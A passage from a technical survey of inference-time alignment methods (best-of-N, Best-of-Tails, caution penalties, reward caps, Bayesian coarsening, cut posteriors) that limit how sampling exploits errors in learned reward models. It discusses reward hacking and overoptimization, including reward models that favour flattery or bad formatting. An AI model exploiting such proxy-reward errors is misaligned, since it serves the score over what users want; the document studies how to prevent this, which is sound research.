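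HedgeTune needs labels only once, and they may come from a judge that is too expensive for everyday use. But it needs labels for answers in the score range that the selection rule will pick. With 1,000 draws, best-of-N returns an answer from the top 0.1% of scores 63% of the time, while a random set of 1,000 labelled answers contains only about one from that range.

Searching for a zero rate of change can also lead to the wrong setting. When the calibration curve has several peaks, the true reward can switch between rising and falling more than once. Under reward grokking, where the true reward falls before it rises, the only setting with zero rate of change is the worst one. A developer therefore has to check that the true reward is higher at the setting the search finds than at weaker and stronger settings.

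### Adapting caution to each prompt

Best-of-Tails, by Hsu and colleagues, sets a different level of caution for each prompt without using true-reward labels. Its penalty is the Tsallis divergence, a family with an order a, which becomes the KL divergence as a approaches 1 and the chi-squared divergence, up to a constant factor, at a = 2. The weight for an answer is

[1 + (a − 1) · r(y)/beta]^(1/(a − 1))

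At a = 2 the weight is linear in the reward, and as a approaches 1 it becomes exponential. If ordinary answers in the bad-region example have a reward of zero, the bad region gets 49% of the probability at a = 1.1, 0.7% at a = 1.5 and 0.16% at a = 2. Best-of-Tails divides these weights by their sum instead of solving for a constant inside the bracket. Adding the same amount to every reward would therefore change its choices, but not those of the exponential tilt or InferenceTimePessimism.

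For each prompt, the method draws N answers and scales their scores to between 0 and 1. It then uses the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values, on roughly the top √N scores to calculate κ, which is large when many answers score near the maximum. The order is a = 1 + κ/(κ + κ0), where κ0 is a reference value, such as the median κ across prompts. A prompt with κ = κ0 gets a = 1.5, and one with κ = 3κ0 gets a = 1.75.

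Hsu and colleagues argue that a strong preference for high scores is needed to pick out exceptional answers when high scores are rare, but that it gains little and risks exploiting reward errors when many answers already score near the maximum. They support this with bounds that compare exponential and linear weights at the same beta, which raises the problem of scale again. In their formula for the second case, the exponential weight at a temperature of beta + 1 has the same penalty for reward error as the linear weight at beta. Part of the linear weight's apparent robustness could therefore come from a milder setting.

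Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with three base models on GSM8K, a competition mathematics set and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, using up to 1,024 answers per prompt. Accuracy with best-of-N and soft best-of-N often peaked and then fell as the number of answers grew. InferenceTimePessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the later decline. The pattern was similar on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where a reward model's scores served as the true reward. They report these results as curves, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state.

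The method requires choosing beta, κ0 and the number of top scores to use, and validating each choice. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 answers, and that it can be inaccurate when the scores have several separate peaks. A more basic limitation is that κ depends only on proxy scores, so two prompts with identical scores get the same level of caution even if the top answers are right for one and wrong for the other.

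### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The chi-squared penalty treats all departures from the base model alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider this too conservative. They instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. Their method, which they call caution, reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for visiting states it can't yet predict.

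The method trains a small network on ordinary answers from the base model to predict the internal features that the reward model computes for each answer. The network should predict well on answers similar to its training data and badly on unusual ones. At inference time, the method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each answer's reward and returns the answer with the highest result.

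The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and OASST, the weak reward model from the GSM8K table, as the proxy. Yu and colleagues trained the prediction network only on answers to GSM8K training problems, so the other two test sets show how it copes with unfamiliar tasks. These are the accuracies at N = 512:

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
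| Reward only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination also beat 79.3%, the best accuracy that the reward alone reached at any N. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. The penalty therefore helps, but much of the improvement on the harder sets could come from relying less on a poor reward model.

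Yu and colleagues' best accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 81.0% when they trained the network to predict the reward model's features, but only 74.9% when they trained it to predict random features. A more powerful prediction network did slightly worse than a simple one, apparently because it also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

Some of the gain from the penalty may come from filtering out badly formatted answers. For one problem in the paper, the reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Bad formatting might also explain the 1.7% score on BigBench-Hard, where many questions are multiple-choice and guessing should do better.

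The method requires prompts, answers from the base model and access to the reward model's internal features, but no human labels for training the network. Choosing the strength of the penalty is harder, because the best strength depends on how reliable the reward model is, which the prediction error doesn't measure. On GSM8K, a fairly wide range of strengths worked well. Errors in familiar-looking answers remain a problem. For example, if the base model often flatters the user and the reward model gives flattery high scores, the network will have been trained on many flattering answers and the penalty will be small.

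With caution, the strength of selection also still depends on N, because the method returns the answer with the highest of N scores. A larger N gives it more chances to select an answer that both the reward model and the penalty score incorrectly. In the main GSM8K results, the combination's accuracy at N = 512 was already 1.5 points below its peak.

### The dispute over best-of-N

A simpler response to reward errors is to keep best-of-N and choose N well. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that this is nearly the best any method can do. Huang and colleagues, including Block, had proved that best-of-N falls short of the best possible performance even with an ideal N. The results are compatible because they measure different things.

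| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the reward model | Average squared difference between proxy and true reward | How often the two rank a pair of base-model answers differently |
| Performance | Average true reward | How often the answer beats one from the base model |

Let δ be the pairwise error, π the policy used for comparison, and X(M) = Σ max(0, π(y) − M · p0(y)). X(M) is the part of π's probability that a policy cannot match if it may make no answer more than M times as probable as the base model p0 does. Sriraman and Block show that best-of-N's shortfall in win rate is at most N · δ + X(N), ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than the minimum of M · δ + X(M) over all M, up to a constant, so best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

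Their measure of error, like best-of-N, depends only on how the proxy ranks answers. They also argue that it is unclear what a numerical true reward would mean when people only compare pairs of answers.

According to both papers, best-of-N exploits reward errors when N is too large. To limit this, Sriraman and Block draw N answers and return one at random from the top N/M. M then controls how cautious the method is, and increasing N only makes the cutoff more precise. In the bad-region example, M = 16 limits the chance of returning an answer from that region to about 0.16%, however large the region's excess reward is. In the running example, M = 2.5 restricts the choice to B and C, and B is returned 75% of the time when N is large. The designer still has to choose M, and the best value depends on δ and on how far the base model is from the comparison policy.

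Sriraman and Block also construct problems in which the chi-squared target, even with the best beta, has a shortfall in win rate any chosen number of times larger than that of their own target. This result depends on the metric, as best-of-N's optimality does. A procedure whose answer is better by 0.01 in 98% of cases and worse by 1 in the other 2% wins 98% of comparisons, but its average true reward is about 0.01 lower. Win rate is a reasonable measure if the designer cares which of two essays a reader prefers. When a few answers could do serious harm, the size of the loss matters, and Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in average true reward.

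The mathematics experiments can't settle the dispute because every answer is graded as either right or wrong. With such grading, a higher win rate is equivalent to a higher average reward, and Huang and colleagues' theory predicts that best-of-N will be close to optimal if N is well chosen. They suggest that grading a proof's reasoning as well as its final answer would be more likely to reveal a difference.

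## What would coarsening the reward achieve?

The linear weight and the penalty for unfamiliar answers both come from reinforcement learning. Bayesian statisticians face a similar problem, because with enough data, a slightly wrong model can make them nearly certain of a false conclusion. In *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2015) propose conditioning on the data being close to what the model would generate, rather than exactly equal to it. The tilted target has the form of a posterior, so the same change might protect it from a flawed reward.

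### Conditioning on nearly correct data

Suppose a model with parameter theta generates ideal data X_1, …, X_n, and a small unknown distortion turns them into the recorded data x_1, …, x_n. The ordinary posterior conditions on the ideal and recorded data being equal, while the coarsened posterior conditions only on the discrepancy between them being below a tolerance R. Because the size of the distortion is unknown, R has an exponential prior with mean 1/alpha.

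Let f_x and f_X be the proportions of each value in the recorded and ideal data, and let KL(f_x ‖ f_X) be the discrepancy. The coarsened posterior then takes a simple form:

1. For given ideal data, the probability that R exceeds the discrepancy is exp(−alpha · KL(f_x ‖ f_X)). Averaging this over the datasets that theta could generate gives the coarsened likelihood of theta.
2. For similar proportions, the KL divergence is roughly a squared distance, so the exponential is roughly a bell curve with a variance proportional to 1/alpha.
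3. By the central limit theorem, the proportions f_X scatter around the model's probabilities in another bell curve, with a variance proportional to 1/n.
4. Averaging one bell curve over the other adds the variances. The total is proportional to 1/n + 1/alpha, as if the sample size were n · alpha/(alpha + n).

The ordinary likelihood has n in its exponent, so reducing the sample size by this factor amounts to raising the likelihood to a power:

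coarsened posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^zeta (approximately), with zeta = alpha/(alpha + n)

Statisticians call the right-hand side a power posterior. With few data, zeta is close to 1 and the posterior changes little, but with many, it is only about as confident as alpha observations would justify. The argument covers data with finitely many possible values. In the published version, *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2019) prove under mild conditions that the approximation is good when n is much smaller or much larger than alpha.

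Their simplest example tests the hypothesis that an experiment succeeds with probability exactly ½ against the alternative that every other probability is equally likely. If a distortion might shift the success rate by 0.02, their rule gives alpha = 1/(2 · 0.02²) = 1,250. Suppose the true probability is ½, but faulty records show 51% successes in 100,000 trials. By their formulas, the true hypothesis has a probability of about one in two million under the ordinary posterior and 96% under the coarsened one. If the records showed 56%, well beyond the tolerance, its coarsened posterior probability would be only 0.4%.

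An analysis of 2,379 births shows how coarsening can discard useful information. The ordinary posterior used about 10 of 72 possible terms to predict a baby's weight. With alpha = 100, a power of 0.04, it typically used only the baby's length. With alpha = 500, it also used the mother's weight and, less certainly, the length of the pregnancy. Some of the ten terms may only have been compensating for errors in the model, but the stronger coarsening, alpha = 100, also dropped the length of the pregnancy, which surely matters.

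### One score per answer

When each answer has a single reward score, raising exp(r/beta) to the power zeta only raises the temperature from beta to beta/zeta. The result, exp(r/(beta/zeta)), is the ordinary tilt at that higher temperature, so the ranking of the answers stays the same.

The tilted target p_beta is already a kind of coarsened posterior. It results from conditioning on an answer's distance from perfection, r_max − r(y), being below an exponentially distributed tolerance with mean beta. An answer y meets this condition with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/beta), which is also the probability that rejection sampling for p_beta accepts it. Coarsening again only raises the mean tolerance from beta to beta/zeta.

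In the bad-region example, a power of 1/3 reduces the excess reward from 15 beta to 5 beta, which cuts the region's share under the exact target from 99.7% to 1.5%. It would shrink the share of a region of correct proofs in the same way. In the three-answer example at beta = 0.5, the best power is about 0.45, which raises the average true reward from 0.27 to 0.38. This is well below the 0.76 that the true tilt achieves, because the proxy still ranks C above B.

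The formula alpha/(alpha + n) doesn't help choose the power here. Its derivation compares proportions in a sample of n observations, but a single answer has one stipulated likelihood and no sample.

Khattar and colleagues tested this kind of weaker tilt in robot experiments with faulty simulators. Softer selection improved on hard selection, as reported earlier, but very soft selection lost most of the benefit of having 75 candidates. A selection strength of 16 worked best when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and 8 worked best when it responded too strongly. When the simulator misjudged positions, a strength of 2 raised safe completion only from 44.5% to 45.8%. No single strength was best on both safety and completion for every error.

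### Where the number of observations has a meaning

Preference data do form a sample. Miller and Dunson extend their method to regression, in which a model predicts outcomes from inputs. The Bradley–Terry model fits this description because it predicts a rater's choice from two answers. A coarsened posterior over reward functions would therefore raise the probability of the n recorded choices to the power alpha/(alpha + n). Miller and Dunson tested regression only with linear models, so the application to reward models is derived from their method rather than tested by them.

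Suppose raters compare 10,000 pairs of equally good answers and choose the longer one 55% of the time. The fitted reward gap is 0.20, with a standard error of 0.02, so the ordinary posterior puts practically all its probability on longer answers being better. If the designer thinks that shared biases could shift the raters' choices by five percentage points, alpha is 200 and the standard error rises to 0.14, which makes the data compatible with no real preference.

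However, the estimated gap is still 0.20, so a sampler that uses only the estimate will favour long answers as much as before. The extra uncertainty helps only if the procedure uses it, for example by subtracting two standard errors from the gap, which lowers it to −0.09. Averaging exp(gap/beta) over the posterior would favour long answers even more. At beta = 0.1, the wider posterior multiplies the long answer's average weight by about 2.7, because the exponential gives most weight to the largest gaps.

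Coarsening can change the ranking of answers when some features are rare in the preference data. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 comparisons concern whether an answer cites its sources, and they suggest an effect of 0.6. With a standard normal prior, the ordinary estimate is 0.55. After coarsening, the 50 comparisons count as one and the estimate drops to 0.11. This is below the estimate of 0.20 for length, a bias that coarsening leaves almost intact because there are many data on it.

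We could also treat the scores added up over a solution's steps as a sample. If a process reward model overrates every step slightly, the total error grows with the number of steps. To limit this, we could multiply each solution's total by alpha/(alpha + n), where n is its number of steps. As n grows, the result levels off at alpha times the average step score. For example, a solution with five steps that score 1 each has a total of 5, and one with 20 steps that score 0.5 each has a total of 10. With alpha = 5, the adjusted totals are 2.5 and 2, so the shorter solution wins. This too is only a derivation, and a weaker one, because Miller and Dunson's version for time series assumes that the process behaves the same way throughout, which is unlikely for the steps of a proof.

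Several reward models can also count as several observations. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* considers m equally good models that choose between a right and a wrong answer, with normally distributed scores and a correlation of η between any two models. Together they are worth only

m / (1 + η(m − 1))

independent models. With η = 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2. Under the same assumptions, the correct weight for each model is 1/(1 + η(m − 1)) times what it would be if the errors were independent. For ten models this is a power of 0.18, so adding up their scores at full weight would make the tilt 5.5 times too strong.

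This is the closest match to Miller and Dunson's idea, because evidence with shared errors accumulates only up to a limit. But equal weights still don't change the ranking by total score. An average correlation can also be misleading, since models that usually make different mistakes may all overrate the same rare region.

### Caps, bins and pass marks

The review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains why a power can't correct a systematic error. With a lot of data, a posterior from a wrong model concentrates around the parameter value that makes the model closest to the data in KL divergence. The power changes how tightly it concentrates, but not around which value. To learn a different value, statisticians replace the log-likelihood with another measure of fit, such as one that limits the influence of outliers.

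Miller and Dunson likewise point out that the choice of discrepancy determines which errors a coarsened posterior tolerates. Relative entropy (KL divergence) suits slight changes in a distribution's shape, while a measure such as the Wasserstein distance is better for outliers because it changes little when a small share of the data moves. The bad region's errors are rare and enormous, so it is more like an outlier than a slight change in shape.

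A cap on the reward is a simple way to limit such errors. Add to the bad-region example a good region with base probability 0.001, which the reward model correctly scores 8 beta above ordinary answers. The exact targets are then:

| Target | Good region | Bad region |
|---|---|---|
| Full exponential tilt | 0.9% | 98.8% |
| Power of 1/2 | 4.4% | 14.6% |
| Power of 1/3 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Cap at 8 beta | 70% | 7.0% |
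| Cap at 4 beta | 5.2% | 0.5% |

No power gives the good region more than 6.4%. A power shrinks every gap in score by the same factor, so one strong enough to control the error of 15 beta also removes most of the correct advantage of 8 beta. The cap at 8 beta removes only the part of the score above that level. The two regions then have equal scores, so their relative probability depends only on the base model, which produces the good answers ten times as often.

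Capping the proxy at 1 in the three-answer example gives B and C the same score. At beta = 0.5, this raises the average true reward from 0.27 to 0.62. As beta shrinks, the average approaches 0.75 with the cap and zero without it. Both examples place the cap where the scores stop being informative, but a designer would not normally know where that is. If C were the best answer, the same cap would cut its probability from 66% to 21%.

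Even a badly placed cap limits how far the exact target can move from the base model. If every reward lies between 0 and B, the exact target multiplies no answer's base probability by more than exp(B/beta), and its KL divergence from the base model is at most B/beta.

Rounding scores into bins removes small differences between answers in the same bin, but it leaves an error of 15 beta almost unchanged if the bins are narrow. It can also enlarge small differences between scores on either side of a bin edge. If we round down to whole numbers, scores of 0.99 and 1.01 become 0 and 1. At beta = 0.5, this raises the factor by which the tilt favours the second answer from 1.04 to 7.4.

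A pass mark gives every answer above it the same bonus B and every answer below it nothing. Bayesian coarsening has an equivalent when the tolerance is fixed instead of exponential. With many data, the posterior then excludes every theta outside the tolerance and returns to the prior inside it. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* proves that a pass mark is the best reward between 0 and B if the learned reward is the user's true utility. The best pass mark for a prompt equals the average utility that the resulting target achieves.

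The assumption about the reward matters a lot. In the three-answer example at beta = 1, with a bonus of 2, the theorem's pass mark would be 1.08. Only C would pass, and the probability of B, the good answer, would fall from 0.38 to 0.18. With a pass mark of 1, B would also pass, and its probability would rise to 0.62. The theorem is meant to overcome a base model that rarely produces what the user wants, so its pass mark can strengthen a tilt instead of softening it.

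### Experiments with capped rewards

In the ARGS experiment described earlier, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* tested caps of 5 and 2 per token. Both caps lowered the reward model's scores but raised the win-or-tie rate, as judged by GPT-4, when the tilt was strong.

Capping also lost useful information. The paper compared plain caps with a smoothed pass mark, in which the reward rises along an S-shaped curve instead of jumping. It used ARGS and controlled decoding, a method that trains a network to predict the final reward of a partial answer. These are the average scores from the reward model on one of the datasets:

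| Reward used for steering | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Original reward | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Capped reward | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Smoothed pass mark | 3.40 | 3.37 |

In controlled decoding, the cap removed nearly all of the gain from steering. The paper attributes this to ties between excellent and acceptable answers. The smoothed pass mark did best, but the table's measure of success uses the same reward model that guided the decoding, so the results don't rule out reward hacking.

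Two other checks are more informative. GPT-4 preferred answers from the smoothed pass mark to those from the original reward, or rated the two equal, in 67% of comparisons on average. When one reward model guided the decoding and another scored the answers, the smoothed pass mark again beat the original reward in all three settings. The gain was 0.31 where the two models ranked 31% of answer pairs differently and only 0.06 where they ranked 40% differently, though the scoring models' scales may not be comparable.

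The paper also added random noise to the reward, and the smoothed pass mark performed almost as well. But independent noise is an easy test because it doesn't favour any particular kind of bad answer. These experiments show that bounded rewards can help in practice, but they all used greedy token selection, so they don't measure how much an exact sampler would gain from a bounded reward.

### Giving each model its own power

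SLOP, short for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, applies a separate power to each source of evidence. Its target is proportional to

p0(y)^w0 · exp(w1 r1(y) + … + wm rm(y))

A weight below 1 tempers a source, a weight above 1 sharpens it, and a negative weight reverses it. Changing one weight relative to another can change the ranking of answers, which a single power cannot do. The method chooses the weights that give the highest average true reward on a small set of labelled examples.

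One experiment in the paper isolated objective error almost completely by using multiple-choice science questions. The model answered each question with a single letter, so the researchers could sample the target exactly. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled its answers and 66.1% when it always gave its most probable answer. The researchers paired the model with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they controlled, fitted the two weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others.

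The fitted target depended almost entirely on the reward when the reward model was accurate, and gave more weight to the base model when the reward model was mediocre. When the reward model's accuracy fell below 40%, roughly the level of random guessing, its best weight was negative, because its choices had become evidence against an answer. With negative weights ruled out, accuracy fell back to that of the base model alone. Following the reward alone would have been only as accurate as the reward model.

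A second experiment combined the probabilities that four language models gave to solutions of GSM8K problems, with no separate reward model. One model wrote up to 200 candidates per problem. The table shows average accuracy over different numbers of candidates.

| Model that wrote the candidates | One draw | Strongest best-of-N rule | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
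| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement over one draw also appears with best-of-N, so fitting the weights adds between about zero and three points. Always taking the highest combined score beat sampling in every row, so a stronger tilt helped when the weights suited the task.

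The paper also calculates the weights from the four models' average scores and correlations, which is the direct way to correct for shared errors. When Qwen3 wrote the candidates, this worked about as well as fitting the weights. When Gemma-3 wrote them, accuracy was 43.4%, no better than one draw, apparently because the four models' scores were so closely related that the calculation became unstable.

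Khattar and colleagues applied the same idea to robots by refitting the weights on predicted safety and progress. In the tasks near people where best-of-N had deteriorated, safe completion now rose from 80% with 30 candidates to 86% with 75. Over all 57 held-out tasks with the same simulator error, it rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. With an under-responsive arm, the new weights made both completion and safety worse.

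Weights also can't correct an error that can't be detected from the scores. Khattar and colleagues conclude that no rule based only on the simulator's predictions could filter out the unsafe actions that the simulator had predicted to be safe.

### Choosing how much to coarsen

A statistician can choose alpha from the expected size of the distortion, as in the example with 51% successes. When that size is unknown, Miller and Dunson suggest plotting how well the posterior fits the data against how complex its explanation is, for many values of alpha, and picking a value that gives a good fit and low complexity. The choice need not be precise. In one of their simulations, with 10,000 observations, any alpha between 100 and 1,200 put most of the probability on the correct model.

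Jewson lists other ways to set the power, such as matching the spread of the posterior to the variation between repeated samples. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2022) shows that a suitable power can bring the posterior closer to the one the correct model would give. These results could guide the coarsening of preference data, but they do not apply to one fixed score per answer, because there is then no repeated sample and no fit to examine.

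A designer who knows the largest possible score error can calculate a safe power. To keep an error of 15 beta from changing the odds between two answers by more than a factor of 2, the power must be at most (log 2)/15, or 0.046. At that power, a correct score difference of 15 beta also changes the odds by at most a factor of 2, so most of the useful signal is lost.

The alternative is to tune the power, the cap or the weights on labelled answers, as HedgeTune does for selection strength. This tuning has the same weakness with rare errors. A random set of 200 labelled answers has a 2% chance of including one from a region with base probability 0.0001. If the reward model is accurate everywhere else, the tuning would therefore usually favour a strong tilt with no cap.

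## What would cutting feedback from the reward achieve?

A power, a cap or a bin treats a reward's scores as fixed numbers. A designer can instead replace the reward function with a distribution over the reward functions that fit the preference data. But combining this uncertainty with the tilt by ordinary Bayesian inference can make an answer more probable because its quality is uncertain. Statisticians face a similar problem in models built from several parts, and they use a cut posterior to stop an unreliable part from changing beliefs about a reliable one.

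### Two modules and a feedback term

Pharmacologists use one model for how the body processes a drug and another for how the drug affects the body. The effect model uses estimates from the processing model, which they usually trust more. In *Better together?*, Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017) call such components modules and ask when a statistician should fit them separately.

Suppose a trusted module has data D1 and a parameter phi. A suspect module has data D2, depends on phi, and has a further parameter eta. Under Bayes' rule, the full posterior is

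p(phi, eta | D1, D2) = p(phi | D1, D2) · p(eta | phi, D2)

and the beliefs about phi are

p(phi | D1, D2) ∝ p(phi | D1) · p(D2 | phi)

The feedback term, p(D2 | phi), is the probability of the suspect module's data for a given phi, averaged over the prior for eta. If the suspect module is wrong, this term can favour false values of phi that compensate for the mistake.

The cut posterior leaves out the feedback term:

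p_cut(phi, eta) = p(phi | D1) · p(eta | phi, D2)

Only the trusted module now determines phi. Uncertainty about phi still carries over to eta, because the distribution of eta depends on phi (Nott, Drovandi and Frazier, 2023, *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*).

Jacob and colleagues illustrate the problem with 100 unbiased measurements of a quantity whose true value is 0, and 1,000 measurements with a bias of 1. All have a standard deviation of 1. The model includes an unknown bias but expects it to be small, with a prior standard deviation of 0.1. The two sets of measurements averaged about 0.06 and 1.04. From these figures we can calculate both posteriors:

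| | Full posterior | Cut posterior | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity (phi) | 0.52 ± 0.07 | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 0 |
| Bias (eta) | 0.47 | 0.89 | 1 |

The model's prior favors a small bias, so the 1,000 biased measurements count as much as about 91 unbiased ones. The full posterior is therefore narrower than the cut posterior, even though its estimate is about seven standard deviations from the truth.

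Jacob and colleagues also scored each approach by the log probability it gave to the data, predicting each measurement in turn. For the unbiased measurements, the full model scored −165, worse than the trusted module alone (−144.5) and even the prior (−151.4), which learns from no data. For the biased measurements, the cut scored worse than the full model (−1,443 against −1,423), although it gave a better estimate of phi.

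### Treating "the answer is good" as data

In reward tilting, the preference data D and the parameters theta of a reward function r_theta form the trusted module. The second module contains the answer y, with the base model p0 as its prior. Its only "data" is the stipulated observation that the answer is good, with likelihood exp(r_theta(y)/beta). Frazier and Nott (2022), in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference*, define cut posteriors for modules like this one, in which a loss function replaces the likelihood. By their formula, the feedback term here is the normalising constant of the tilted target:

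Z(theta) = Σ_y p0(y) exp(r_theta(y)/beta)

Joint inference over answers and rewards multiplies the probability of each reward function by Z(theta). It therefore favours reward functions that give high scores to the base model's answers, even though there is no new evidence about quality.

If E is the average over the posterior for theta given D alone, the two distributions over answers are

p_full(y) ∝ p0(y) · E[ exp(r_theta(y)/beta) ]

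p_cut(y) = E[ p0(y) exp(r_theta(y)/beta) / Z(theta) ]

We sample from the cut posterior by drawing theta from its posterior given D and then drawing an answer from the tilted target for that theta.

The full posterior averages an exponential, so the highest plausible rewards dominate. If our uncertainty about an answer's reward is Gaussian with mean m and variance s², the average weight is

exp( m/beta + s²/(2 beta²) )

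The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. With s = 1, it multiplies the answer's weight by 1.6 at beta = 1, 7.4 at beta = 0.5 and about 270,000 at beta = 0.2. Reward models tend to be least certain about answers unlike those in their training data, so joint inference would favour unfamiliar answers, whereas pessimism would penalise them.

### An example with one uncertain answer

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and beta is 1. Answer A has base probability 0.99 and a known reward of 1. Answer B has base probability 0.01, and its reward is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise.

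Under the full posterior, A's weight is 0.99 · e = 2.69. B's average weight is 0.01 · (0.1 · e^10 + 0.9) = 22.0, so B gets 89% of the probability.

For the cut posterior, we normalise each case before averaging. The tilted target gives B a probability of 98.8% if its reward is 10 and 0.4% if its reward is 0. The average, weighted by 0.1 and 0.9, is 10%.

A third option is to tilt by the mean reward. B's mean reward is 1, the same as A's, so B keeps its base probability of 1%.

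| | Full posterior | Cut posterior | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of B | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of returning an answer worth 0 | 80% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Average true reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average true reward minus the KL penalty | −2.76 | 0.85 | 1 |

The last three rows assume that the 10% chance of a high reward is accurate. All three then have the same average true reward, but joint inference usually returns a worthless answer and has a large KL penalty. If the true chance of a high reward were 5%, the full posterior would still give B 80% of the probability, and its average true reward would drop to 0.60.

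The feedback also changes beliefs about the reward. The probability that B's reward is 10 rises from 10% to 90%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a rater prefers B to A rises from 34% to 93%. A few real comparisons would probably show that the 93% prediction is wrong.

Tilting by the mean reward does best here, as it does in general, because it maximises the designer's objective averaged over theta, which is the expected mean reward minus the usual KL penalty. The cut posterior is therefore not the best choice if the designer trusts the beliefs about theta and wants the highest average for this objective.

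Cutting feedback has an advantage when a few reward functions give extreme scores that the designer doesn't trust. In the next table, B still has a 10% chance of being good, but its reward when it is good varies.

| B's reward if it is good | Full posterior | Cut posterior | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 10% | 36% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10% | 99% |

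With the cut, a reward function with posterior probability 0.1 can add at most 0.1 to the probability of any answer, however high a score it gives that answer. This limits the damage when a reward of 100 comes from one faulty reward model among ten. But if a reward of 100 is a real possibility, tilting by the mean reward is the right choice, because it favors the answer that might earn it.

### The constant that preference data leave open

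Joint inference is also flawed because preference data determine rewards only up to an added constant. Adding a constant c to every reward under one theta multiplies Z(theta) by exp(c/beta), so adding a different constant for each theta changes which reward functions the feedback favours.

In the two-answer example, we could subtract the highest reward under each theta from every reward under that theta, which is the convention that makes exp(r) a valid probability. If B is the excellent answer, the rewards of A and B become −9 and 0. If B is worthless, they become 0 and −1. The predicted preferences don't change, but the full posterior now gives B 0.5% of the probability instead of 89%.

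The bonus for uncertainty therefore depends on a convention that we can't test by comparing answers. The cut posterior still gives B 10%, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z(theta). Tilting by the mean reward still gives B 1%.

### How feedback can enter a sampler unnoticed

Ordinary reward tilting has no feedback, because it uses one fixed reward model. Statisticians call this a plug-in approach. Feedback can appear when a developer represents uncertainty with several reward models or with a judge that gives a different score each time.

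If the developer runs soft best-of-N and picks a reward model at random for each candidate, the output approaches the full posterior as N grows, because each candidate and its reward model act as one joint draw. If the developer instead picks one reward model per prompt and uses it for all candidates, the output approaches the cut posterior. In the two-answer example with 1,000 candidates, the procedure returns B about 58% of the time with a reward model picked per candidate and 10% with one picked per prompt.

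Averaging exp(r/beta) over the reward models before choosing an answer also produces the full posterior. The developer can get the cut posterior from the same scores by normalising the candidates' weights separately for each reward model and then averaging the normalised weights. Every reward model has to score every candidate, but the language model needs to generate the candidates only once.

### Where a distribution over rewards comes from

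Cutting feedback requires complete reward functions that we can apply to all candidates, and not every Bayesian reward model supplies them. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a model that reads some example preferences and then predicts a distribution for the probability that one answer beats another. It gives each answer a utility and a confidence score. The difference between the utilities sets the mean of the distribution, and the confidence scores set how narrow it is.

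This design limits overconfidence. Suppose the prior is uniform and the penalty for departing from it has full weight. The training loss for one observed preference is then lowest at a predicted probability of 2/3, which matches Bayes' rule. Standard training would push this probability towards 1. With more example preferences, the model's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, rose from 60.5% to 70.8%.

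However, each of these distributions describes only one pair. If we drew a preference probability separately for each pair, the results could form a cycle that no single reward function fits. A developer who wants to use a cut could instead train several complete reward models on resampled preference data and treat them as approximate draws of theta.

No published experiment appears to have compared the full posterior, the cut posterior and the mean reward for tilting a language model. The case for cutting in this setting rests on the algebra above and on evidence from statistical models. An important difference is that the suspect module in those models usually has real data, so a cut discards some information. The second module's observation in reward tilting is stipulated, so discarding its feedback loses no evidence about theta.

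This doesn't apply to real observations made after generation. If a program passes its tests or an expert checks a proof, the result is evidence about the reward function, so it can properly change beliefs about theta.

### Errors that a cut leaves in place

Cutting feedback doesn't help when all plausible reward functions share the same error. If every one of them scores the earlier region of bad answers, which has base probability 0.0001, 15 beta too high, the region gets 99.7% probability under the full posterior, the cut posterior and the mean reward. If only a tenth of them make this error and the rest score the region correctly, it gets 97% under the full posterior, 10% under the cut posterior and 0.04% under the mean reward.

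Biases that raters share are a likely source of common errors. In the earlier example of raters who favour longer answers, the reward gap of 0.20 had a standard error of only 0.02. At beta = 0.1, the bonus for uncertainty multiplies the longer answer's weight by only 1.02, so cutting the feedback changes almost nothing.

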